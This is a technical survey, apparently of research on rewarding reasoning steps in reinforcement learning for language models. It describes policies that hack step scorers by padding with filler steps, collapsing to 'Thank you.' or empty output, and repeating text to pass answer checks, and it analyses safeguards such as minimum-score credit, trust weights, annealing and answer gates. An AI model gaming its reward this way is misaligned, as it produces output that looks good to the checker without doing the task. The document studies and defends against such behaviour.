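The loss was much larger for LLaMA. The scorer had been trained on text from Qwen models, so LLaMA's solutions were less like its training data from the start. The scorer did far less harm when Ye and colleagues used its scores only to choose which responses to train on.

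### Why padding pays

Padding is easiest to see when the step scores are added up. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with a reward for each step and another for the right answer. The policy began writing long series of tiny steps, such as "Find known numbers" and "Solve", and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. Some of the meaningless steps scored only 0.1 or 0.2, but each one added to the total. One such response had a return of 146.42, while a right answer is worth 1.

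Averaging stops a policy from profiting from any step at all, but it still rewards steps that score above the current average. Take a three-step solution in which only the middle step is difficult:

| Version | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.60, 0.90 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With six meaningless steps | original + 6 × 0.20 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| With six safe restatements | original + 6 × 0.95 | 8.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
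| Opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Suppose a group contains three copies of the original and one version padded with safe restatements of the question, all with the right answer. If the reasoning reward is the mean, the padded version gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a restatement that scores 0.95 gets 0, and a poor step that scores 0.4 gets -0.4. Delta uses the differences between the scores of adjacent steps, so repeating a step no longer raises the total. Both made training more stable. But under Clip, the highest possible total for the steps is zero, which a nearly empty response can also get, so the answer reward has to discourage such responses.

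*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often repeat early steps to collect partial credit again. To discourage this, its scorer subtracts 0.3 when a response uses circular reasoning and fails to reach the right answer.

### Taking the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the hacking to summing the step rewards. When rewards are summed, the credit for each step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose their scorer, which can give negative scores, gives 0.9 to each of three planning steps, then −0.6 and −0.2 to two wrong steps. The first step gets a credit of 1.9 and the fourth gets −0.8. Training therefore encourages the planning and discourages the attempt to solve the problem, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything.

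The PURE method assigns credit using the lowest step score in a solution. If that score is −0.6, every step up to and including the worst one gets a credit of −0.6, and later steps get zero. Training then makes the whole path to the error less likely, and adding good steps elsewhere doesn't raise the credit.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, runs that summed the scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 their average benchmark score was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training on the minimum score, with no answer reward, raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for the answer reward alone. But reward hacking still began at step 270, and it eventually appeared in every run that relied only on the scorer.

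By then the policy was writing things like "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so a harmless opening like "Thank you." gets the same score even when nothing follows and it is useless as a solution. Using the minimum step score removes the reward for padding, but it can make saying almost nothing the best strategy, as the last row of the table shows. Tiwari and colleagues had also used the minimum with the Qwen scorer when their policy collapsed to one sentence.

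A variant of PURE subtracted the other responses' average step reward at every step, so a response with more steps had it subtracted more times. The policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step, which defeats the purpose of scoring each step.

Checking answers on a tenth of the questions prevented much of this. With about 800 checked questions and 7,200 unchecked ones, the 7B policy trained stably and averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. Nearly all of its lead over training with the answer reward alone came from AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0% against 45.3%. Two other base models also did better with the mixture, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the benefit is probably real, but it may be smaller than the 7B policy's average lead.

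The answer check can fail too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector didn't flag.

### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

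Researchers ran into similar problems long before language models. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) describe a simulated bicycle from 1998 that earned a reward for driving towards a goal but no penalty for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point. In a simplified version, every step loses 1 point and the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, without limit. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

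Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this into a general rule called potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state *s*, and adds the following reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which later rewards count for less. A policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa. When there is no discounting (γ = 1), the reason is easy to see. Over a whole response with *T* steps, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once:

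$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential, Φ(*s*ₜ) at *t* = *T*, is zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). The policy cannot change this total because it depends only on the question.

For reasoning, a state is the question plus the steps so far, and the potential could be a scorer's estimate of the chance of success. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 for the question alone, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 after the first three steps, and set to 0 when the response ends. The added rewards are the changes in the estimate, +0.3, −0.1, +0.3 and −0.9, which sum to −0.4. A filler step that leaves the estimate at 0.9 adds no reward. The sum is also −0.4 for every other response to the question, because the estimate always starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.

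The guarantee holds only if the discount in the formula matches the one used in training, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. The potential can otherwise be badly wrong without breaking the guarantee. But unless further assumptions are made about the problem, any reward that doesn't have this form may make a worse policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, and that even a bonus given only once can change which behaviour is best.

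Reasoning rewards don't generally meet these conditions. A sum, mean or minimum of step scores isn't a difference of potentials. A reward that uses differences but omits the final return to zero doesn't meet them either. In the example, the total would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and a policy could increase it with a last step that the scorer overrates.

Researchers who borrow potential-based shaping usually acknowledge that they lose its guarantee. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, rewards the change in a probe's correctness after a tool call. This reward has the form the theorem requires, but the method applies it to whole responses and normalises it within the group, so the paper cites the theorem as support for the design and doesn't claim the full guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise uses potential-based shaping only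 as a model of how to credit steps well.

Even a reward that met every condition would not improve explanations. If it were given as one number per response, every response in the group would get the same −0.4, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group's mean reward. If it were applied step by step, it could speed up learning by moving credit to the useful steps. But all policies that always answer correctly would still be equally good, including one whose reasoning is nonsense. A reward that favours sound reasoning has to change which policies are best, so it can't guarantee that they stay the same, and it depends on the scorer being right.

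### Would a better scorer be enough?

Training could not exploit a perfect scorer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used a nearly perfect one, a program that checked every step of generated word problems, and it improved training even when its score was weighted heavily. For ordinary mathematics, developers have to choose among imperfect scorers, and the usual measures of quality are poor predictors of which ones training will exploit.

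Policies hacked Cheng and colleagues' scorer even though it averaged 57.5 on ProcessBench, which they report as the best result at the time. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the answer reward alone gave 49.9% accuracy. Blending it with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer gave 47.3%, and blending it with a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer gave 47.5%.

The best comparison comes from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which trained two scorers on the same solutions, using the same type of model. One learned from human labels for the steps, and the other from the probabilities that a language model assigned to marking each step right or wrong. When picking the best of eight solutions, they reached accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

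The labelled and unlabelled scorers behaved very differently as training rewards, even though both used Cheng and colleagues' minimum. With the labelled scorer as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, and the 1.5B version collapsed after several hundred. With the unlabelled scorer, both models completed training without any sign of hacking, and the 1.5B model averaged about four points more on three benchmarks than with the answer reward alone. A third model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, eventually hacked both scorers. The researchers investigated why the unlabelled scorer was more robust but couldn't fully explain it. Unusual accuracy at finding errors wasn't the reason, since this scorer averaged only about 48 on ProcessBench.

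Other results suggest that a reward model's effect may depend on what it learns to compare. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a thinking reward model only on pairs of reasoning texts that had both reached the right answer, so it had to learn differences other than whether the answer was correct. Adding its score during reinforcement learning improved results by up to 3.9% across several models and tasks. The typical gain was smaller, but the result shows that a learned reasoning reward can help.

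Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a scorer by training a policy against it before relying on it. This takes more resources than running a benchmark, but it tests the scorer on the texts that optimisation produces. The test should use the policy the developer intends to train, since the unlabelled scorer worked with two policies and failed with the third.

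## Trusting the reasoning reward only as far as it agrees with the answers

A learned scorer may judge algebra well but misread diagrams, and a fixed weight applies its reasoning reward equally to both. A trust weight reduces the reward's influence on questions where the scorer seems unreliable. Those questions are hard to identify because nobody has labelled the reasoning, so *SophiaVL-R1* (Fan et al., ICLR 2026) uses the answers as a guide. Its method, Trust-GRPO, reduces the scorer's influence on a question if the scorer rates the wrong responses above the right ones.

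### From scores to a trust weight

The policy writes eight responses to each question. A rule checks the answers, and the scorer gives each response's reasoning a score $q_i$ from 0 to 1. Trust-GRPO then splits the group in two. Responses with an answer reward of at least 0.5 count as right and the rest count as wrong. It averages the reasoning scores in each part and computes the trust weight, $w$:

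$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \bar q_{\text{right}} \ge \bar q_{\text{wrong}} \\ e^{\,\bar q_{\text{right}} - \bar q_{\text{wrong}}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The total reward for a response is

$$R_i = y_i + 0.3\,w\,e^{-t/T}\,q_i$$

where $y_i$ is the answer reward, $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps, which was 1,500. The factor $e^{-t/T}$ reduces the reasoning reward as training goes on, which is called annealing. GRPO then turns the total rewards into advantages as usual.

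Suppose a group of four responses has two right ones, with reasoning scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The right responses average 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.8, so the trust weight is $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. At the start of training, this cuts the weight on the reasoning reward from 0.3 to about 0.2.

| Answer | Reasoning score | Advantage, answer reward only | Advantage, weight 0.3 | Advantage, with trust weight |
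|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.07 | +1.04 |
| Right | 0.3 | +1.00 | +0.93 | +0.96 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | −1.00 | −1.07 | −1.04 |

The scorer scored both wrong responses above both right ones, yet the correction changes each advantage by only about 0.03, because a weight of 0.3 already kept the scorer's influence small in a mixed group. The correction is larger relative to the reasoning reward's contribution. It shrinks the gap between the two right responses by about a third, from 0.14 to 0.09.

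This design adds almost no computation because the answer checks and reasoning scores already exist, whereas many other ways of estimating a scorer's uncertainty require running it several times on each response. Fan and colleagues justify annealing by arguing that guidance on reasoning is most useful early in training, when sound reasoning often fails to reach the right answer and flawed reasoning sometimes reaches it by chance. They expect the answer reward to become more reliable later.

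A better argument for annealing is probably that the scorer gets less reliable as the policy's texts become less like the ones the scorer was trained on. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, saw this pattern with a different scorer, which rated each step of a model's reasoning about images. That scorer helped early in training but helped less as the policy changed.

### How much the two factors can do

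Reasoning scores lie between 0 and 1, so the trust weight is lowest when every right response scores 0 and every wrong one scores 1. Even then it is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The annealing factor also ends at 0.37. The table shows the resulting weight on the reasoning reward:

| Trust weight | Start of training | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no disagreement) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.67 (the group above) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
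| 0.37 (complete disagreement) | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

A scorer that got everything backwards would therefore keep more than a third of its influence.

Annealing gives mixed groups some extra protection. When only one response in a group of eight is wrong, every right response is certain to have a positive advantage only if the weight is below 1/7. Annealing alone brings the weight below 1/7 after about 1,113 of the 1,500 steps. From then on, a reasoning score can't make a right answer's advantage negative, or a wrong answer's positive, in any mixed group whose answer rewards are 0 or 1.

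The trust weight is less dependable because it compares the average reasoning scores of right and wrong responses. In the earlier group of eight, the only right response scored 0 for reasoning, one of the seven wrong responses scored 1, and the other six scored 0. The overrated response had an advantage of +0.41. The other six bring the average for wrong responses down to 0.14, so the trust weight is 0.87 and the advantage only falls to +0.31. If the right response had scored 0.2, it would have been above that average, so the trust weight would have been 1 and the overrated response would have had an advantage of +0.37.

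Averages over a few responses are also noisy. Imagine a scorer whose scores have nothing to do with the reasoning or the answer and simply vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. In groups with four right and four wrong responses, the right ones would score higher on average about half the time, purely by chance, and the scorer would keep its full weight. In the other groups it would lose about 10% of its weight on average. Overall, this useless scorer would keep about 95% of its influence. A useful scorer that rated right responses 0.1 higher on average, with the same amount of noise, would still lose some weight in about a quarter of the groups. (These figures assume that the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.)

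Reward hacking doesn't necessarily lower the trust weight either. Suppose padding raises a reasoning score from 0.6 to 0.9, and half of the right responses and half of the wrong ones contain it. Right and wrong responses then have the same average reasoning score, so the trust weight is 1. At the start of training, each padded response in an evenly split group gets an advantage about 0.18 higher than an unpadded response with the same answer, so the policy will learn to pad. Trust-GRPO can only detect a scorer's mistakes if they favour wrong answers, and most of the exploits seen in training, such as repetition and confident filler, can accompany any answer.

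In uniform groups, where the responses are all right or all wrong, one of the two averages doesn't exist, so the formulas leave the trust weight undefined. An implementation has to substitute some value. If all the answer rewards are equal, any positive value cancels out, as the annealing factor does, and only a trust weight of exactly 0 would switch the reasoning reward off.

The choice of value does matter for tasks with graded answers. Most of the training questions for *SophiaVL-R1* are multiple-choice or have numerical answers, but some ask for free text. For these, the answer reward is the average of three measures of word overlap with a reference text. If every response to such a question scores below 0.5, the whole group counts as wrong even though the answer rewards differ. For reading text in images, the paper defines the answer reward as the negative of the word error rate. Taken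 literally, that reward cannot exceed 0, so every response would count as wrong and the trust weight would be undefined.

The trust weight also protects better answers less when answer rewards are graded. On the open-ended question mentioned earlier, the response with eight relevant points scored 0 for reasoning and the one with six scored 0.8, which gave a trust weight of 0.45. If their answer rewards had been 0.55 and 0.45 respectively, the less complete response would have had a slightly higher total reward at the start of training, 0.558 against 0.55.

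### Agreement as evidence

The scorer's most useful comparisons are between responses with equal answer rewards, but these are hard to check. Trust-GRPO instead checks whether the scorer tends to score right responses higher than wrong ones, and treats failure as a sign that the scorer's other comparisons on the same question are unreliable too.

It is often reasonable to trust the reasoning reward only as far as it agrees with the answers. If the scorer has misread a diagram, it will probably prefer responses that misread it the same way, and it will also rank the correct responses less accurately. The answer check is also a good standard for judging the scorer because, as Agrawal and colleagues note, a policy can't easily game a trustworthy check.

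Suppose valid reasoning always leads to the right answer, and a perfect scorer gives 1 to valid reasoning and 0 to everything else. Every wrong response then scores 0, so the right responses can't have a lower average score than the wrong ones. In this idealised case, any trust weight below 1 would prove that the scorer had made a mistake.

The proof fails for real scores because they are graded. In the train journey example, where the correct answer is 150 minutes, suppose two responses say that two hours is 100 minutes and half an hour is 50, and answer 150. Their reasoning deserves a low score, say 0.2. A third response works out 150 correctly but then writes 105 as its answer, and deserves perhaps 0.9 for its reasoning. A fourth leaves out the last half hour and answers 120, which might deserve 0.5. The average score is 0.2 for the right responses and 0.7 for the wrong ones, so the trust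 weight is 0.61, and the scorer loses 39% of its influence even though every score was sensible.

Groups like this should be most common when a question is hard but its answer is easy to guess, because many of the right answers are then lucky and many of the wrong ones come from serious attempts that failed. A reasoning reward can also add the most on these questions.

The paper's main illustration of the trust weight seems to be a case of this kind. The question shows an undirected graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, and asks whether it contains a cycle. One response wrongly answers no, saying that the graph branches like a tree, and its reasoning scored 0.8. Another correctly answers yes, but its reasoning scored 0.2 because the "cycle" it gives goes from point 2 to point 5 and straight back, which only retraces one line.

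The trust weight for this group was 0.49, and Fan and colleagues present the case as a sign that the scores may be unreliable. That is true of the score of 0.8, which was far too generous to a response that had misdescribed the picture, but the score of 0.2 was deserved. The trust weight halved both the unjustified bonus and the justified penalty, because a single factor for the whole group scales every reasoning score equally and leaves their order unchanged.

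A scorer can have full trust weight without being useful. If a scorer gave 1 to every response with a right answer and 0 to every response with a wrong one, it would agree with the answer check on every question, and its trust weight would always be 1. But it would never change an advantage, because all the right responses would get the same total reward, as would all the wrong ones. The trained scorer in *SophiaVL-R1* is not that extreme, but some of its agreement with the answer check may come from predicting whether answers are right.

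The trust weight has only a mild effect, which limits the harm as well as the benefit. In the train example, if a sound response that scored 0.9 replaced one of the two lucky ones, the right responses would average 0.55 and the trust weight would be 0.86. At the start of training, the sound response would still receive a reward 0.18 higher than the lucky one, compared with 0.21 higher at full trust.

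Researchers could test the inference directly and fairly simply by having experts rank the correct responses in a sample of groups by reasoning quality. They could then check whether the scorer's rankings are less accurate in groups with low trust weights. Fan and colleagues instead offer three worked cases, and the graph question suggests that low trust doesn't always mean the scorer has ranked the reasoning badly.

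### Results on seven benchmarks

Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images, and removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics with images, and the other benchmarks are more general. MME scores are point totals, and the rest are percentages.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU | MME | ChartQA | MMBench | MMStar |
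|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 44.0 | 57.4 | 2306.0 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 64.3 |
| Answer reward only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 2298.2 | 87.2 | 83.4 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning reward, no safeguards | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 2366.8 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 65.0 |
| Annealing only | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 2363.3 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 65.2 |
| Annealing and trust weight | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 | 2403.8 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 66.7 |
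| Both, with an untrained scorer | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 | 2347.1 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 65.7 |

Without safeguards, the reasoning reward did worse than the answer reward alone on five of the seven benchmarks. Fan and colleagues report that training was clearly unstable. Annealing improved six of the seven scores. Adding the trust weight improved all seven, and the full method earned the highest answer reward during training.

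The "answer reward only" row uses the GRPO scores from the paper's main comparison. In the ablation table of the May 2025 version, the row labelled GRPO is almost identical to the untrained model's row, which makes the other variants look better than they should. Fan and colleagues conclude from that table that even an untrained scorer improves on GRPO. Compared with the GRPO scores in the main comparison, the variant with the untrained scorer is ahead on five benchmarks, one of them by only 0.1, and behind on MathVista and MMMU.

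*SophiaVL-R1* also reports that its model beats LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which has ten times as many parameters, on most benchmarks. This is weak evidence for Trust-GRPO, because even before Trust-GRPO training, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the larger one on four of the six benchmarks for which the paper gives both scores.

The differences between the variants are small enough for chance to matter. MathVista's test set has 1,000 questions, so the trust weight's gain there is 11 questions. The most striking result within MathVista is on logical reasoning, where accuracy rises from 24.3% with the answer reward alone to 35.1%. The percentages imply that this category has 37 questions, which would make the rise one from 9 correct answers to 13. The improvement on all seven benchmarks is better evidence, because a lucky set of test questions is unlikely to explain it. But it shows only that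 one trained model was better than another. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and a run that happens to go well could easily raise every score.

Two further experiments give a rough idea of how much runs vary. In the first, Fan and colleagues replaced exponential annealing with a straight-line decrease over the same range. The two annealing factors start and end at the same values and never differ by more than 0.08, or about 0.02 after multiplication by 0.3. The straight-line version still scored 1.1 points lower than the standard version on MathVista (70.2) and 1.3 points lower on MMBench (84.1). The trust weight's gain on MathVista was also 1.1 points. It seems much more likely that differences of about a point can arise by chance than that training is so sensitive to the exact shape of the decrease.

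The other experiment based the trust weight on the scorer's consistency. The scorer rated each response three times, and the weight was $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the three scores. Inconsistent scores barely lower this weight. Scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.99, and even scores of 0, 0 and 1 give 0.80. If the rest of the method stayed the same, the run was therefore close to one with annealing and no trust weight. It scored 69.1 on MathVista, 1.1 points below the annealing-only run, and 85.1 on MMBench, 1.4 points above it.

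Fan and colleagues take this as support for their formula, which scored higher on both benchmarks. The result is a weak test of the idea that consistent scores are more reliable, because the weight was always near 1. The MMBench comparison is also uncertain, because the May 2025 paper lists the full method at 85.4 in one table and 84.5 in another. If 84.5 is correct, the variance-based version scored higher on that benchmark.

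Annealing has somewhat stronger support, since it raised the MathVista score by 2.8 points and the MMMU score by 3.3. But it also lowers the average weight over the run from 0.30 to about 0.19. Without a run at a constant weight of 0.19, we can't tell whether the timing matters or 0.3 was simply too high. There is also no run with the trust weight but without annealing, so we don't know whether the trust weight would help on its own.

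The size of the gains is also a little puzzling. Neither safeguard changes anything in groups where all the answer rewards are equal, and in the mixed group worked through above, the trust weight moved the advantages by 0.03. Small changes could accumulate over 1,500 steps, and the graded tasks could also contribute, since the weight matters more there. Still, crediting such a small correction with a gain of more than a point on most benchmarks should require strong evidence.

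### Accuracy and supported answers

These benchmarks all measure final answers, so they don't show whether the trained policy reasons more soundly or reports its reasoning more faithfully. That is an odd gap for a method meant to reward good thinking. A related experiment suggests that accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of reasoning.

Jia and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-parameter model but used different training data. They tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, and a judge model checked whether the reasoning supported the answer given. In one failure, the reasoning derived −11 and the final answer was 10, which happened to be correct. They compared answer-only training with three ways of adding a reasoning reward, each at a weight of 1:

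| Training | Right answers | Right and supported | Right but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Answer reward only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Plus a step scorer | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Plus a judge scoring each response | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| Plus a judge ranking the right responses | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from right answers that the reasoning didn't support. Adding a judge that scored each response left accuracy nearly unchanged but raised the share of supported right answers by 4.9 points. Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of that benefit. The accuracy figures for *SophiaVL-R1* could therefore understate the benefit of its reasoning reward, or they could include a growing number of unsupported answers.

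That experiment applied neither a trust weight nor annealing to the judge's score, and the score's nominal weight was more than three times the starting weight in Trust-GRPO. The judge was a 20-billion-parameter model that wrote an assessment before giving a score, whereas the scorer for *SophiaVL-R1* has 3 billion parameters and outputs only a number. A better scorer may reduce the need for safeguards, but this comparison can't establish that, because the data and benchmarks differ and Jia and colleagues did not test Trust-GRPO.

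Their most successful method avoids the comparison that the trust weight depends on by showing the judge only the right responses to a question. The judge sorts these into tiers. Each response earns one point for every response in a lower tier and half a point for every other response in its own tier. The method divides this total by the number of other right responses, then subtracts the group's average. If one of four right responses is best, two tie for second and one is worst, they receive +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Wrong responses always get a total reward of 0.

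This applies the reasoning reward exactly where the answer check can't distinguish between responses, and an impressive argument for a wrong answer gets no reward. But the method can't detect a bad ranking. If the judge ranks padded responses higher, they get the bonus. The check on support is also narrow. It tests whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer, so a flawed derivation that reaches the right number by luck would pass.

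### Other signs that a score can be trusted

Later methods judge reliability by consistency rather than by the gap between right and wrong responses. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several of them. SCS disturbs the image, or cuts the reasoning short and has the policy finish it again. If the results disagree, it gives the original reasoning less weight. GRPO-CARE uses a separate reference model to estimate how well the answer fits the reasoning, and rewards a good fit. The paper's own method, RoAR, gives right responses a bonus for agreeing with other responses in their group, so it doesn't need disturbed images or a second model.

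SCS could catch many of the lucky guesses that distort the trust weight. A policy that guessed between two options would often guess differently on a second attempt, while a sound derivation should lead to the same answer again. However, a consistent misconception or a memorised answer would also produce the same answer every time. Agreement between responses has a similar weakness, because a mistake that most of the group shares looks reliable. Jia and colleagues add that methods that perturb the input work best on questions with a fixed set of answers, and that a reference model becomes a worse guide as the policy moves away from it.

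Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, estimate trust for a whole reward instead of for each question. Before the main training, they briefly train the policy on each reward separately and measure how far it moves. They trust the reward that moves it least, because they expect the policy to move a long way when a reward has easy shortcuts. In every setting they tested, the most trusted reward was correctness. Their other rewards were for properties such as short responses and fast programs, so it's unclear how well the test would work on a reasoning scorer. A good scorer might move the policy a long way by improving reasoning that was poor to begin with.

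The same experiments suggest that shrinking a reward without removing it may not be an adequate safeguard. When Li and colleagues lowered the weight on the secondary reward, accuracy still collapsed, but later, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. A reasoning score is usually harder to raise than a brevity reward, so the collapse may be slower or may not happen. But if a policy has found an easy way to raise its reasoning score, a trust weight that never falls below 0.37 probably only delays the collapse.

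## Gates and filters that let the answer check decide

A trust weight can reduce a doubtful reasoning reward but never removes it. Stricter methods use the answer check to decide when the reasoning score counts. ReCode and several similar methods reward reasoning only in responses with correct answers. VeriGate uses the reasoning score only when every response in a group is wrong. PROF uses the score to choose which responses the policy trains on, rather than adding it to the reward.

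### Rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right

ReCode has the simplest gate. Fan and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, with the scorer they had built from improved and damaged reasoning. A program counts as right only if it passes every test, and the reward is

$$R_i = y_i + y_i\,q_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one, and $q_i$ is the reasoning score from 0 to 1. (There is also a point for correct formatting, which cancels when every response in the group earns it.) A wrong program earns 0 however good its explanation is, and a right one earns between 1 and 2.

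The group that illustrated the trust weight had two right responses, with reasoning scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Here are its advantages under the ungated sum, $y_i + q_i$, and under ReCode's gate:

| Answer | Reasoning score | Ungated sum | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | +1.26 | +1.14 |
| Right | 0.3 | +0.63 | +0.85 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.63 | −0.99 |
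| Wrong | 0.7 | −1.26 | −0.99 |

The sum penalises the better-scored wrong response only half as much as the other, while the gate penalises both equally. No wrong response in a mixed group can have a positive advantage, because 0 is the lowest reward. A right response can still have a negative advantage if its reasoning scores much lower than that of the other right responses.

With the gate, if every answer in a group is right, the reasoning scores decide the advantages, as they do under the ungated sum. The policy can therefore still learn to prefer sounder solutions to questions it has already mastered. If every answer is wrong, every reward is 0, so the question provides no signal.

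The gate also gives no credit for good reasoning that narrowly fails. Fan and colleagues note that a well-planned program can fail because of a missing import, and it then gets the same score of 0 as a nonsensical program.

ReCode averaged 58.5% over nine programming scores, compared with 54.9% for GRPO without the reasoning reward and 50.4% for the model before training. It did at least as well as GRPO on all nine. But the gain is less firm than the average suggests, because nearly half of the 3.6-point lead over GRPO comes from seven questions. Two of the nine scores are for the easy and medium parts of LiveCodeBench, which have only 41 and 53 questions, judging by the percentages. ReCode solved four more easy questions and three more medium ones than GRPO. In mathematics, ReCode averaged 51.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. The two tied on MATH-500, and ReCode solved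 ten questions on AIME 2024 while GRPO solved eight.

Two side results are more encouraging. On LiveCodeBench, ReCode's responses were 23.4% shorter on average than those of the policy trained without a reasoning reward, so it probably wasn't earning reward by padding. Fan and colleagues also put a general-purpose reward model behind the same gate, and the policy did worse over the first 500 steps, so the gain seems to depend on what the score measures, not only on the variation it adds to groups whose answers are all right. Their evidence that the reasoning itself improved is mainly worked examples.

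They also trained a policy with the ungated sum. Its reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while its performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. With the gate, the score rose gradually and stayed moderate. The ungated run is a clear case of reward hacking, but the sum gave the reasoning score a weight of 1, so a failed program with a perfect reasoning score earned the same reward as a working program with a reasoning score of 0. The experiment doesn't show how the gate would compare with a sum that used a weight of 0.3.

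H2R's gate gives a right response a reward of

$$R = 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4)$$

where $p$ is a judge's rating of the reasoning from 1 to 5, and gives a wrong response 0. Tu and colleagues sampled only two responses per question, which happens to make their test of the gate unusually clean, because in a group of two only the order of the rewards matters. The judge's instructions also capped wrong responses at 3. Without the gate, a right response would still have earned at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, assuming the weights stayed the same. The gate can therefore only have mattered when both responses were wrong.

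Accuracy was 45.65% with the gate and 39.13% without it. That gap is three of the 46 test problems, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that learning from the better-written of two wrong answers lowers accuracy. Most of H2R's overall improvement comes from including worked solutions to the earlier parts of each problem in the prompt during training. Without these hints, accuracy was 30.43%.

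### Partly open gates

Some answers are only partly right, so the gate could open gradually. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case where it did. Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching, with a reward that summed five terms. One measured how much the answer overlapped with the correct one, another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved passages, and the other three penalised excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

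As a remedy, Verma multiplied the other four terms by a smooth function of the overlap, which is 0 when nothing overlaps, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer. GRPO uses the reward as a plain number and never differentiates it, so Verma is mistaken to argue for a smooth gate on the grounds that it keeps the reward differentiable. But a smooth gate lets a nearly correct answer earn some credit for good behaviour, which may be useful when answers are free text.

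Strict gates have done better than gradual ones in direct comparisons. When Fan and colleagues multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests that a program passed, performance was lower than with the strict gate. Under this gradual gate, an incorrect program that passes eight out of ten tests still receives 80% of its reasoning score. A version of H2R that gave wrong responses some reward reached 41.30%, between the results for the strict gate and no gate.

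### Lucky answers and multiplied rewards

ReCode's gate gives every right answer at least half of the maximum reward, including one that the policy reached by invalid reasoning. A stricter option is to multiply the answer reward by the reasoning score. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, did this for a model that answers questions about images. A judge model answers three yes-or-no questions about each response:

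- Is the reasoning logically sound?
- Do its statements agree with the image, the question and general knowledge?
- Does the answer follow from it?

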